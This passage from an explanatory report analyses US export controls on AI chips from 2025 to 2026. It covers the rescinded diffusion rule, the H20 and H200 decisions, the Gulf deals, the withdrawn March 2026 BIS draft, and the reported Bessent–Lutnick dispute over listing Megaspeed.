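Treasury and the NSC more likely wrote part of the rule than all of it. They plausibly settled the main policy and drafted some of the new provisions, and BIS staff turned the result into a complete regulation. BIS's claim that they wrote the rule would then be exaggerated but partly true. An agency has little reason to invent a claim that two powerful parts of the government could immediately deny, and neither has denied it. Treasury also had relevant expertise, the NSC had the means to organize the work, and the August report is consistent with both being involved. But BIS had already started on the foundry and diffusion provisions, and according to The Information's sources, Commerce was finalizing the text in November.

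Even if the sentence is accurate, BIS chose to publish it. No law requires an agency to tell the public which other department drafted its rule, and agencies rarely do. The other two readings concern Commerce's motive, and either could be right whether or not Treasury and the NSC wrote the whole rule.

Commerce may have wanted to disown a rule it had resisted. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had opposed tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China. The rule was bound to anger chipmakers, data center operators and five foreign governments, and it came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Attributing the rule to others gave its critics someone besides Commerce to blame. Naming Treasury was particularly awkward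 for Bessent, who had led the trade talks with China in 2025. This motive would also explain why neither Lutnick nor Kessler praised the rule in the release.

One difficulty with this account is that Commerce did not distance itself from the rule in the rule's own text. BIS described the control there as "a logical extension of existing controls", and Commerce committed to watching for countries that tolerate evasion. The reluctance shows only in the press release. Lutnick may have accepted the policy by then but resented how other officials had imposed it on him, or the people who prepared the rule may have had different loyalties from those who prepared the release.

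Commerce's other possible motive was to answer the charge that it had blocked action. On the Friday, Bessent had said on television that Commerce was responsible for drafting the rule. In a release dated the following Sunday, BIS said that Treasury and the NSC had written it. Whether or not anyone meant this as a reply to Bessent, it was useful to Lutnick. If Treasury and the NSC had been drafting the long-awaited rule, they were responsible for part of the wait, and Commerce had published the text promptly once it was ready.

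This is only partly successful as a defense. Bessent's complaint was about Megaspeed, and a rule on data centers does not explain why Megaspeed was missing from the Entity List. Commerce gave a better answer late on 16 November, in a joint statement with the Justice Department that set out what Commerce's own agents had done about Megaspeed since 2024. In the press release, Commerce instead gave the credit to others, which made it easier for critics to say that the department acts only when forced. The Information had suggested only days earlier that the rule could help Commerce push back on criticism, but that would have worked better if Commerce had presented the rule as its own.

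Of the two motives, disowning the rule explains more of the release, including why it has no quotations and why it mentions "direction" as well as drafting. The timing fits both motives, and Lutnick's staff may have had both. Treasury or the White House could instead have insisted on the sentence to claim credit for acting on China while Lutnick was in trouble. But officials who wanted that credit would probably also have claimed it in their own names, and neither Bessent nor Rubio seems to have done so.

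## How did the administration decide on chip sales abroad before the November rule?

From January 2025 to the summer of 2026, the Trump administration had no worldwide rule of its own on AI chip exports. It made separate decisions about particular chips and buyers, and Trump made the biggest ones himself. Commerce drafted a worldwide rule in early 2026, but a White House official objected to it, and Commerce withdrew it about two weeks after sending it for review.

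### Biden's rule and the missing replacement

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule days before it left office. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely and barred sales to arms-embargoed countries such as China. Most other countries faced caps, including all five that the November 2026 rule later singled out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia asks US government to ease AI GPU export rules* put the usual cap at roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the model before the H200, per country. A company in one of these countries could also buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

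Companies were due to start complying with the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. In April, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it, arguing that it would push other countries toward cheap Chinese products. Nvidia also wanted the rule changed. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and promised a replacement (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime.

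The diffusion rule was legally still in effect a year later, though, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO reviewed the matter after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it to. Its decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), points out that Commerce had published two versions of its announcement. In one it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had only "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO also concluded that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

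In spring 2025, officials considered a replacement that would abolish the three groups of countries and require licenses worldwide, with access depending on agreements between governments, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Reuters. They also considered lowering the exemption for small orders from 1,700 chips to 500. By late July, people in the White House and Commerce were debating whether to issue a replacement at all, according to two industry sources cited in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). Semafor noted that not issuing one would give Trump more flexibility in the trade talks with China, a priority for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Warren was still complaining about the lack of a replacement in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released on 30 July 2026.

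### The H20: restricted in April 2025, released in July

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and made it slow enough to comply with the limits of the time. In early April 2025, the administration dropped a plan to restrict the chip after a dinner that Jensen Huang attended, according to OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025). It was unclear whether he spoke to Trump there. Days later, the government restricted the H20 anyway, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell.

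The April restriction lasted about three months. In July, Jensen Huang met Trump, and Nvidia then said that it would get its licenses. Lutnick defended the change on CNBC. According to Axios, he said that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that "fourth best is where we have come out that we're cool." *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) also quotes him as saying that China's developers should get "addicted to the American technology stack." The Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who had praised Commerce for the restriction, now wanted an explanation.

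In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in return for export licenses. Bessent was as supportive as Lutnick. He told Bloomberg TV that "there are no national security concerns here" and placed the H20 "four, five, six levels down the chip stack", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025). He called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

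Lutnick and Bessent were therefore publicly on the same side in the summer of 2025, against critics from both parties in Congress. The Chinese government then told companies to avoid the H20, so the policy led to much less trade than either man had hoped.

### Chips for the Gulf

Some officials feared that the agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, both American partners, would give China access to chips sent there. When Trump visited the region in May 2025, his administration was considering letting the UAE buy more than a million advanced Nvidia chips. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42, the Emirati company due to receive some of the chips, would cut all its ties with China, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

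Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, argued for giving the UAE access. The New York Times later reported that this had worried some administration staff, because Witkoff's family had business with the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42. As Business Standard (2025) summarized the report, one of Tahnoon's firms was to invest $2 billion in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Witkoff and Trump families had founded. The White House agreed to the chip sales two weeks after Witkoff's son announced the investment. The timing explains the staff's concern but does not prove that the investment influenced the decision.

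The chips were slow to arrive. Lutnick, whose department had to license them, reportedly insisted that the Emiratis first finalize their promised investments in the United States. The delay frustrated both Jensen Huang and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, according to investingLive's *Nvidia's UAE chip deal stalls over US investment demands and China concerns* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* adds that a White House spokesman responded that Sacks and Lutnick were both "integral to the President's AI agenda", and that an Nvidia executive reportedly had no concerns about the deal.

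BIS issued the first licenses by early October 2025, but these were for chips that American companies such as Oracle would use in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Local companies had to wait until 19 November, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42's allowance was a small fraction of the several hundred thousand chips a year that the UAE had expected.

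### No Blackwell chips for China, but H200s for a price

Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation of chips in 2025, far more capable than the H20. Jensen Huang wanted to sell it in China, and Trump planned to discuss Huang's request with Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. Before the meeting, Marco Rubio told Trump that such sales would threaten national security, according to current and former officials cited in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). Lutnick and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also opposed the sales. Trump did not raise the request with Xi.

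Bessent was open to selling Blackwell chips abroad later. In early November he told CNBC that they might be several levels below Nvidia's best in "12 or 24 months" and that "at that point, they could be sold off," Heavey, Lawder and Chiacu reported for Reuters. He had also judged the H20 by how far it lagged behind the newest chip.

The administration then turned to the H200, which is older than Blackwell but much stronger than the H20. Sacks supported selling it to China. The administration's options ranged from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). A person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg that Trump had concluded the risk was lower because China's Huawei already offered systems with similar performance. Lutnick said publicly that the decision was Trump's and that the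 president was hearing from "lots of different advisers", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% surcharge. Albergotti (2025) first reported the decision in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. Kessler endorsed the policy in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which introduced the rule that put the policy into effect.

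The government collects the 25% as an import duty, although the chips are going to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the January rule favored only shipments from the United States, after testing in a laboratory there, so the chips have to be imported first. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump proclaimed a 25% duty on imports of chips in roughly this class, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

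BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, an exception that matters for the later dispute over remote access. On paper, a Chinese company could now get H200s more easily for a data center in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia. It could still rent chips in Malaysia without a license.

Few chips seem to have shipped at first. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In March 2026, American security requirements were still delaying shipments. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were also discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s on direct sales to each Chinese company. That is about a hundred times the November rule's threshold for data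 centers with Chinese customers, though exceeding that threshold only triggers a review.

### The March 2026 draft

While some officials worked out how to sell H200s to China, BIS was writing a rule to control chip sales to the rest of the world. By late February 2026 it had a 129-page draft, its sixth version, according to a source cited in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. A draft needs Lutnick's signature to leave the department, and this one went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for review. A notice of the review appeared on a government website on 26 February.

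The draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country, as Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 5 March. Alper and Nellis, who described a document seen by Reuters the same day, gave the details. The conditions became more demanding as the number of chips rose:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** The buyer could still need a license. To avoid one, the exporter had to monitor the chips, and the buyer had to use software that stopped them from being linked to others in a larger cluster.
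- **Up to 100,000:** The foreign government had to give assurances to the US government.
- **Up to 200,000:** American export control officials might also visit the site.
- **200,000 or more:** Officials were considering whether to require the foreign country to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0" in the Axios report. Like Biden's plan, the draft applied worldwide, but it dropped his division of countries into groups. It was stricter with close allies, whom Biden had exempted from most restrictions, and it left out his controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The table shows how the two plans and the November rule treat a data center in an allied country and one in Malaysia.

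| | AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | BIS draft, March 2026 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center in Britain | Almost no restrictions | License for nearly all chips | License only if it provides enough computing to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country |
| Data center in Malaysia | National cap, with exceptions | License for nearly all chips | License, unless the recipient is American and does not have enough such customers |
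| Outcome | BIS never enforced it | Commerce withdrew it | In effect since 19 November 2026 |

A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect "what President Trump has said on export controls" or the administration's wish to encourage exports. Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". Commerce posted on X on 5 March that it would not return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" approach. It described internal discussions about "formalizing" the approach behind the Middle East agreements, in which the UAE and Saudi Arabia had promised to invest in the United States.

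Commerce withdrew the draft on Friday, 13 March. An official told Reuters that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft" and that all the reported discussions had been preliminary. A former official said the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

The official descriptions of the draft as early or preliminary are hard to accept. BIS had rewritten it several times, Commerce had sent it out under a procedure that requires the secretary's signature, and other agencies were reviewing it. But it lacked the president's support. Commerce had titled it "AI Action Plan Implementation", after Trump's own plan of July 2025, and so presented it as carrying out his policy. Either Lutnick had misjudged what Trump wanted, or the White House changed its mind once the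 draft became public. The unnamed official's objection fits the first explanation better, but officials often say that a leaked proposal was never the president's policy.

### Licensing delays and staff losses at BIS

By spring 2026, BIS was also struggling to process the licenses that existing rules required. In fiscal year 2023, it had handled 37,943 applications, taking an average of 38 days on each and denying 2%, according to Marine Link. In June 2025, a BIS official acknowledged that applications were taking longer than usual, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025). By August, some BIS staff were accusing Kessler of micromanaging the bureau.

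Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (10 April 2026) attributed the stalled export push to staff losses, licensing bottlenecks and a lack of policy direction. BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of Bloomberg's analysis, *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Turnover among the staff who write rules and review licenses was nearly 20%. Kessler insisted on examining almost every application himself and told companies to "simply call him" to get one approved. The war with Iran had occupied the bureau's leaders since late February. Reviews took months, and the number of licenses BIS processed fell by about 25%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which republished the Bloomberg report.

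Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blamed much of the trouble on the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". She belongs to the opposition, but BIS employees made similar complaints in 2025.

These delays restricted exports even where Trump wanted to increase them, because a company waiting months for a license to ship chips to the Gulf couldn't ship them in the meantime. The March draft would have made the backlog worse by extending the license requirement to countries whose buyers had rarely needed one. By comparison, BIS had expected the January change for H200-class chips to add only about 100 applications a year.

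The staff losses also make it more plausible that Treasury or the NSC helped draft the November rule, since BIS had fewer experienced people to do it. But BIS had produced a 129-page draft that winter despite the same shortage, so it could still write a long rule itself.

### Why the sides kept changing

In March 2026, Commerce wanted stricter controls and a White House official objected. In November, other departments accused Commerce of blocking restrictions. Lutnick's own record was mixed. He had supported selling the H20, but he had also opposed selling Blackwell chips, delayed the UAE's licenses, and sent a plan for worldwide licensing to OMB. The New York Times report that he had resisted tighter limits is hard to reconcile with The Wall Street Journal's account that he opposed the Blackwell sales.

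His actions make more sense if he cared about what the United States could get in return for a license. He made the UAE's chips conditional on its investments, and the March draft would have let Commerce ask the same of other countries. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion to China, but that its worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security. Someone who wants to sell more chips on better terms could therefore also want to require licenses everywhere. This does not explain why he opposed Blackwell sales, since the government could have charged for those too.

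In 2025 Bessent defended licensed sales of older chips to China, and in November 2026 he wanted Commerce to act against Megaspeed over suspected illegal sales. The two positions are compatible, but his earlier remarks make it misleading to describe him as a consistent opponent of selling AI chips to China.

Commerce also had a practical reason to involve others before trying again. It had written the March draft and sent it for review, but the draft failed when the White House did not support it. A new rule backed by Treasury and the NSC would have had a better chance, whoever wrote it. The November rule was also much narrower than the draft, which made it easier to reconcile with Trump's wish to sell more American technology abroad.

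## What is reported about the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick?

According to press accounts, other officials spent about a year urging Commerce to act against Megaspeed, and President Trump approved action three times in 2026, but Commerce did not carry it out. The accounts blame Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler. Nearly all the detail comes from unnamed people, most of them apparently opposed to Lutnick, and Commerce denies the best-known part of the story. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained openly about Commerce on 13 November, but he confirmed much less than the accounts claim.

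Axios reporters Maria Curi and Marc Caputo gave the fullest account in three articles published within 24 hours. On 10 November, *Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Lutnick was among the recipients of an intelligence memo. The next day, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a clash between the two secretaries. About three hours later, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) added what happened afterward in the Oval Office. This longer account relies on six senior people, some of whom heard the discussions themselves while others were only briefed on them.

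### Pressure on Commerce from autumn 2025

Sources told Curi and Caputo that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his top advisers since the fall of 2025 to act against Megaspeed. Commerce already knew the company well by then, having inspected its sites in June 2025. Other officials repeatedly warned Kessler at meetings of deputies, the officials just below cabinet rank. Kessler reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary."

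The same article's sources accused Lutnick of spending a year "undoing" other officials' efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable, because he feared escalating the trade war with China. If they are right about his motive, he was making a policy choice rather than neglecting the matter. The administration made a similar choice in November 2025 when, as part of a truce with China, it suspended the rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.

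Kessler faces a more serious allegation. According to Curi and Caputo, the New York Times reported that he abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a different account in their joint statement of 16 November, saying that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection. Both accounts could be true if Kessler halted some of Commerce's own work around the time Justice took the lead. The departments wrote that they wanted to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but did not say which reports they meant.

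### The memo of May 2026

In May 2026 a highly classified memo warned officials about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Marco Rubio oversaw its drafting. The memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on an investigation of chip smuggling at Megaspeed, and it circulated before Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May, Curi and Caputo reported.

According to the first article, officials "sent" Lutnick the memo, but a source in the second described someone handing it to him personally, which would make it harder for him to argue that he had overlooked it. Commerce did not comment on the first article.

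On 14 May, during the China trip, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The timing doesn't show that Lutnick ignored the memo, because some approvals came before it, as Curi and Caputo point out. Nvidia had disclosed an H200 license in February, and Jensen Huang had spoken in March of licenses covering Chinese customers. In December 2025, Trump himself had announced the policy of selling H200s to China. Commerce could still have reconsidered the approvals after receiving the memo.

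Trump had heard the warning too, according to the New York Times report that Curi and Caputo cite. In that account, Rubio gave it to him in person on the presidential plane, and Jensen Huang came aboard afterward during a stop in Alaska. On 9 November, Trump said that intelligence officials might have shown him the memo but that he didn't recall it. "Certainly, it didn't make much of an impact on me," he added. If the Times is right, Trump let Huang travel with him after the warning, which makes it harder to argue that the memo alone obliged Lutnick to act at once.

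### Three reported approvals

Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China three times, in May, in August and on 5 November. They describe only the third approval in detail.

At a meeting in May, after officials had shared the memo, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing", a source said. This part of the account seems to depend on a single person. The article doesn't give the setting or terms of Trump's decision in August. That month, The Information reported that a small group of officials was working on a remote-access rule, so Trump may have approved work on the rule, action against Megaspeed, or both.

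The article mentions no signed order, so Trump's approval may have been only verbal. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to try to change his mind about the export limit. If Lutnick succeeded, Trump had agreed to wait, and Commerce was not disobeying him by failing to act, though the other officials may not have known this. If Lutnick failed, he was holding up a decision that still stood. The reporting doesn't establish which happened in May or August.

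Trump's remark on 16 November that he understood both sides fits the first possibility better, because presidents do not usually speak so calmly about defiance of their orders.

### The meetings of 5 November

On Thursday 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the Situation Room, the White House's secure conference center.

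One person who had learned of the exchange told Axios that Bessent then asked Lutnick about the Entity List: "How come Megaspeed isn't on the entities list?"

The two Axios accounts differ on Lutnick's reply. In the shorter one, by Curi and Caputo, he stammered and then said, "I don't know. I'll look into it." In the longer one, by Caputo and Curi, the group sided with Bessent, and Lutnick seemed to agree but then muttered, "I need to check with the president." He could have said both at different points in the meeting. The first answer is hard to believe, because his department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The second would have been reasonable if he thought Trump had not made a final decision, but the sources took it as another delay, and one official said, "He's stalling it out."

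According to the longer account, someone in the room then answered, "Great. Why don't we do it today?" At around 5 p.m. the group went to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, whom the article describes as a tech adviser, and Musk supported the four officials who wanted the controls. Lutnick warned that they "will start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing what he warned of. Trump decided against Lutnick, saying, "Let's get it done."

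The argument reportedly continued outside the Oval Office. Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and the others told him that Trump had already made a decision and he should carry it out. A source told Axios that this still hadn't happened.

That complaint appeared in print on 11 November, six days after the meeting, which is not long for a federal agency to prepare and publish a legal notice, even for a single company. The complaint is much stronger if Trump had also given clear approval in May and August, but that is less well documented.

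The people describing these meetings had reasons to emphasize Lutnick's part. The scandal had raised questions about what the government knew about Megaspeed and when. Several of the other participants had known about the memo since May, and they had less to explain if Lutnick was the only obstacle. Neither article includes Lutnick's account of the conversations.

Later events nevertheless fit the general outline. Within three weeks, Commerce had issued the November rule and listed Megaspeed, after a long period of doing neither. In its press release, BIS credited the rule to Treasury and the NSC, led by Bessent and Rubio, who had reportedly prevailed in the Oval Office. These events make it more likely that Bessent and Rubio's side won an argument with Commerce in early November, though they do not confirm any of the quoted words.

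### What Commerce denied

When Axios asked about the reported conversation in the Situation Room, Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said, "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." She repeated the denial for the longer account and declined to comment immediately on its other allegations.

Eichamer denied only an exchange between two men, but she did not dispute that the officials had met, that Trump had approved action, or that Lutnick had resisted it.

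Bessent did not support her denial when CNBC asked him about the reports. "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room," he said (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). If he had never confronted Lutnick, he could easily have said so and helped a colleague, though his answer doesn't confirm the story.

Commerce and Justice gave a longer defense in their joint statement. They credited the investigation to "the excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick and noted that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under Trump. They did not mention the Entity List or the meetings of 5 November. Officials sometimes avoid alerting a suspect in an open criminal case, but that would have been a weak reason to postpone a listing here, because American agents had already visited Megaspeed and interviewed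 Alice Huang in June 2025.

Lutnick and the White House have denied any wrongdoing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Nobody likes Lutnik'* (6 December). Lutnick had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December but sought a closed-door interview instead. After members of both parties objected, he wrote on X on 2 December, "You guys want a public hearing? I have nothing to hide." The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) then announced that he would testify publicly on 17 December. Kessler does not appear to have answered the allegations in public.

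### What Bessent said openly

Reports of the dispute had relied on anonymous sources until Bessent spoke about it publicly in a CNBC interview on Friday 13 November. He said there had been "coordination" and that Treasury, War, State and the Trade Representative's office had favored listing Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen".

The interview confirms that cabinet departments disagreed about Megaspeed. Bessent did not mention the three approvals or accuse Lutnick of disobeying Trump. He also did not explain why Commerce was not outvoted. A majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company to the Entity List, so State, War and Treasury could have outvoted Commerce and Energy if Treasury had voted with the other two.

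Neither Axios account mentions such a vote before November. One possible reason is that Commerce chairs the committee, and a determined chair can slow a case down. Commerce also has to write and publish the resulting rule, which is presumably what Bessent meant by "the pen". The other departments may also have thought that only Trump could make a decision likely to affect relations with China. But the departments had a formal way to press the case, and Bessent did not say whether they had tried to use it.

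Bessent said he was also frustrated because Trump had "made it very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). That is an odd summary of Trump's policy, since Trump had approved sales of the newer H200 the previous December. Bessent may have meant processing speed, because the H200 has more memory than the H100 but is about equally fast. He was talking about chips that physically reach China, not computing power that Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

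### The rivalry and Lutnick's position in the Cabinet

Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since before the administration took office. Curi and Caputo wrote that both wanted to be Treasury Secretary, and that they clashed over trade policy after Trump chose Bessent. This history gives each man's supporters a reason to describe the other unfavorably. But it doesn't explain the whole dispute, because both had defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, and Rubio, Hegseth and Greer all took Bessent's side in the reported Oval Office meeting.

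Lutnick's job seemed to be at risk by 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned. Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out (Renshaw, Landay and Shepardson, 2026, *White House weighs Lutnick’s ouster after Nvidia scandal*). The same day, *Lutnick Fights for His Job as Trump Aides Blame Him* (Schwartz, McGraw and Dawsey, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that some of Trump's top advisers had begun shifting the blame onto him. The Journal's sources mentioned his efforts to stall chip restrictions, his long relationship with Huang, and existing tensions with colleagues. Some of Trump's political allies had already suggested removing him.

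The White House publicly supported Lutnick. It told the Journal that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in him and called him "the most transformative Commerce Secretary in modern history". On Monday 16 November, the day the rule became public, Trump said he did not plan to replace Lutnick and that "He's done a very good job", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026), which relayed a Washington Sun report.

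Trump still supported Lutnick in early December. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that some of Trump's advisers had discussed dismissing Lutnick to protect Trump from the scandal, but that Trump "showed no signs of budging". During a visit to a chip factory in Arizona, Trump said that Lutnick was doing a "fantastic job".

This support is hard to reconcile with the harshest version of the Axios account, in which Lutnick blocked three clear presidential decisions within six months. Trump may have been loyal to a friend of 30 years. He may also have seen the delays as partly his own policy, as his comment about understanding both sides suggests.

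### Listing one company and issuing a general rule

Coverage of the dispute often treats Megaspeed's listing and the remote-access rule as one decision. Bessent's question in the Situation Room and his remarks on CNBC were about the listing. Caputo and Curi refer less specifically to "the export controls, particularly on Megaspeed", which could also include a general rule. The two measures work differently, and an official could have supported one while opposing the other.

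| | Listing Megaspeed | The November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | Seven named companies | Any data center with enough customers from China or another arms-embargoed country, plus most buyers in five countries |
| What needs a license | Everything covered by US export regulations | Advanced AI chips and related items |
| How BIS treats applications for a license | It presumes that it will refuse them | Case by case for data centers with such customers |
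| Who makes the decision | A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce | Commerce, after consulting other departments |
| When it was filed | 23 November | 16 November |

A week after the rule, Commerce added Megaspeed International and six related firms to the Entity List, Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* for The Straits Times. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had taken place. Commerce could have listed the firms months earlier without a rule on remote access. The rule did not make the listing unnecessary, because under the rule alone Megaspeed could still have applied for chips and BIS would have considered its applications.

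In the reported episode closest to the rule, Trump officials approached the American software and cloud company Oracle about canceling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, according to a New York Times report that Rogelberg summarizes. Kessler told them that Lutnick had concerns because canceling would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly said he didn't understand the rush.

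This disagreement was about remote access itself. Nobody in the account suspected Oracle of smuggling, and listing Megaspeed would not have affected the deal, but the November rule could affect it directly. If the chips were going to a data center abroad, Oracle's American headquarters would not exempt them from the requirement based on Chinese customers. An order of 100,000 chips would also be far above the threshold.

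The Oracle episode is therefore better evidence that Lutnick had reservations about restricting rentals than anything reported about Megaspeed. But the account comes from unnamed sources, and Lutnick could have questioned the sudden cancellation of one American company's contract while still supporting a rule with a license process and a 90-day transition.

It is also unclear which measure Trump approved on 5 November. Caputo and Curi describe his decision as a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips. Listing Megaspeed fits that description exactly. The license requirement for five countries fits fairly well, because BIS justified it by the risk of diversion. The requirement for data centers with Chinese tenants fits least, because renting chips to those tenants had been legal. Trump's reported "Let's get it done" may have helped get Commerce to issue the whole rule, but the account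 does not show that he was talking about remote access.

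## What were the arguments for and against tighter controls?

The case against tighter controls included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reported warning about a trade war. Trump officials had also argued that selling China older chips would keep it dependent on American technology. Industry lobbyists said licensing would burden American companies, and Republican senators said strict rules would push other countries toward Chinese products. Supporters of tighter controls replied that Chinese companies were getting the restricted computing power anyway, by renting it abroad or through smuggling.

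Events since 2025 have weakened the dependence argument most, because the Chinese government itself discouraged companies from buying the chips on offer. The trade-war argument is stronger, since China retaliated against American measures more than once in 2025. Renting clearly weakened the shipping controls, but when BIS announced the November rule, it gave no estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

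### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and Nvidia made much the same case. Developers write their AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, and would have to adapt and retest them to use chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. When Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips, Huawei also has less money to improve its own. If the United States kept its performance limit fixed, Huawei would take over the Chinese market as soon as its chips passed that limit, so supporters of this argument wanted to allow sales of better chips as Huawei improved. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note written soon after the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume in July 2025, calls this a "sliding scale" and contrasts it with Biden's "freeze-in-place" controls.

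The software argument is well founded. Rhodium Group judged CUDA far easier to use than Huawei's equivalent and expected Nvidia to find buyers for the H20 easily. But Chinese companies could not choose on quality alone, because energy-efficiency rules China adopted in 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, and in 2025 the government told companies to avoid the chip. Huawei was also reportedly working on software to run CUDA programs on its own chips.

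A sliding scale also gives China a reason to keep supporting Huawei. If the United States permits better Nvidia chips whenever Huawei catches up, each Huawei advance gives Chinese companies both a better domestic chip and a better American one. After the United States temporarily restricted the H20 in 2025, Chinese companies that relied on Nvidia also had to expect the supply to stop again.

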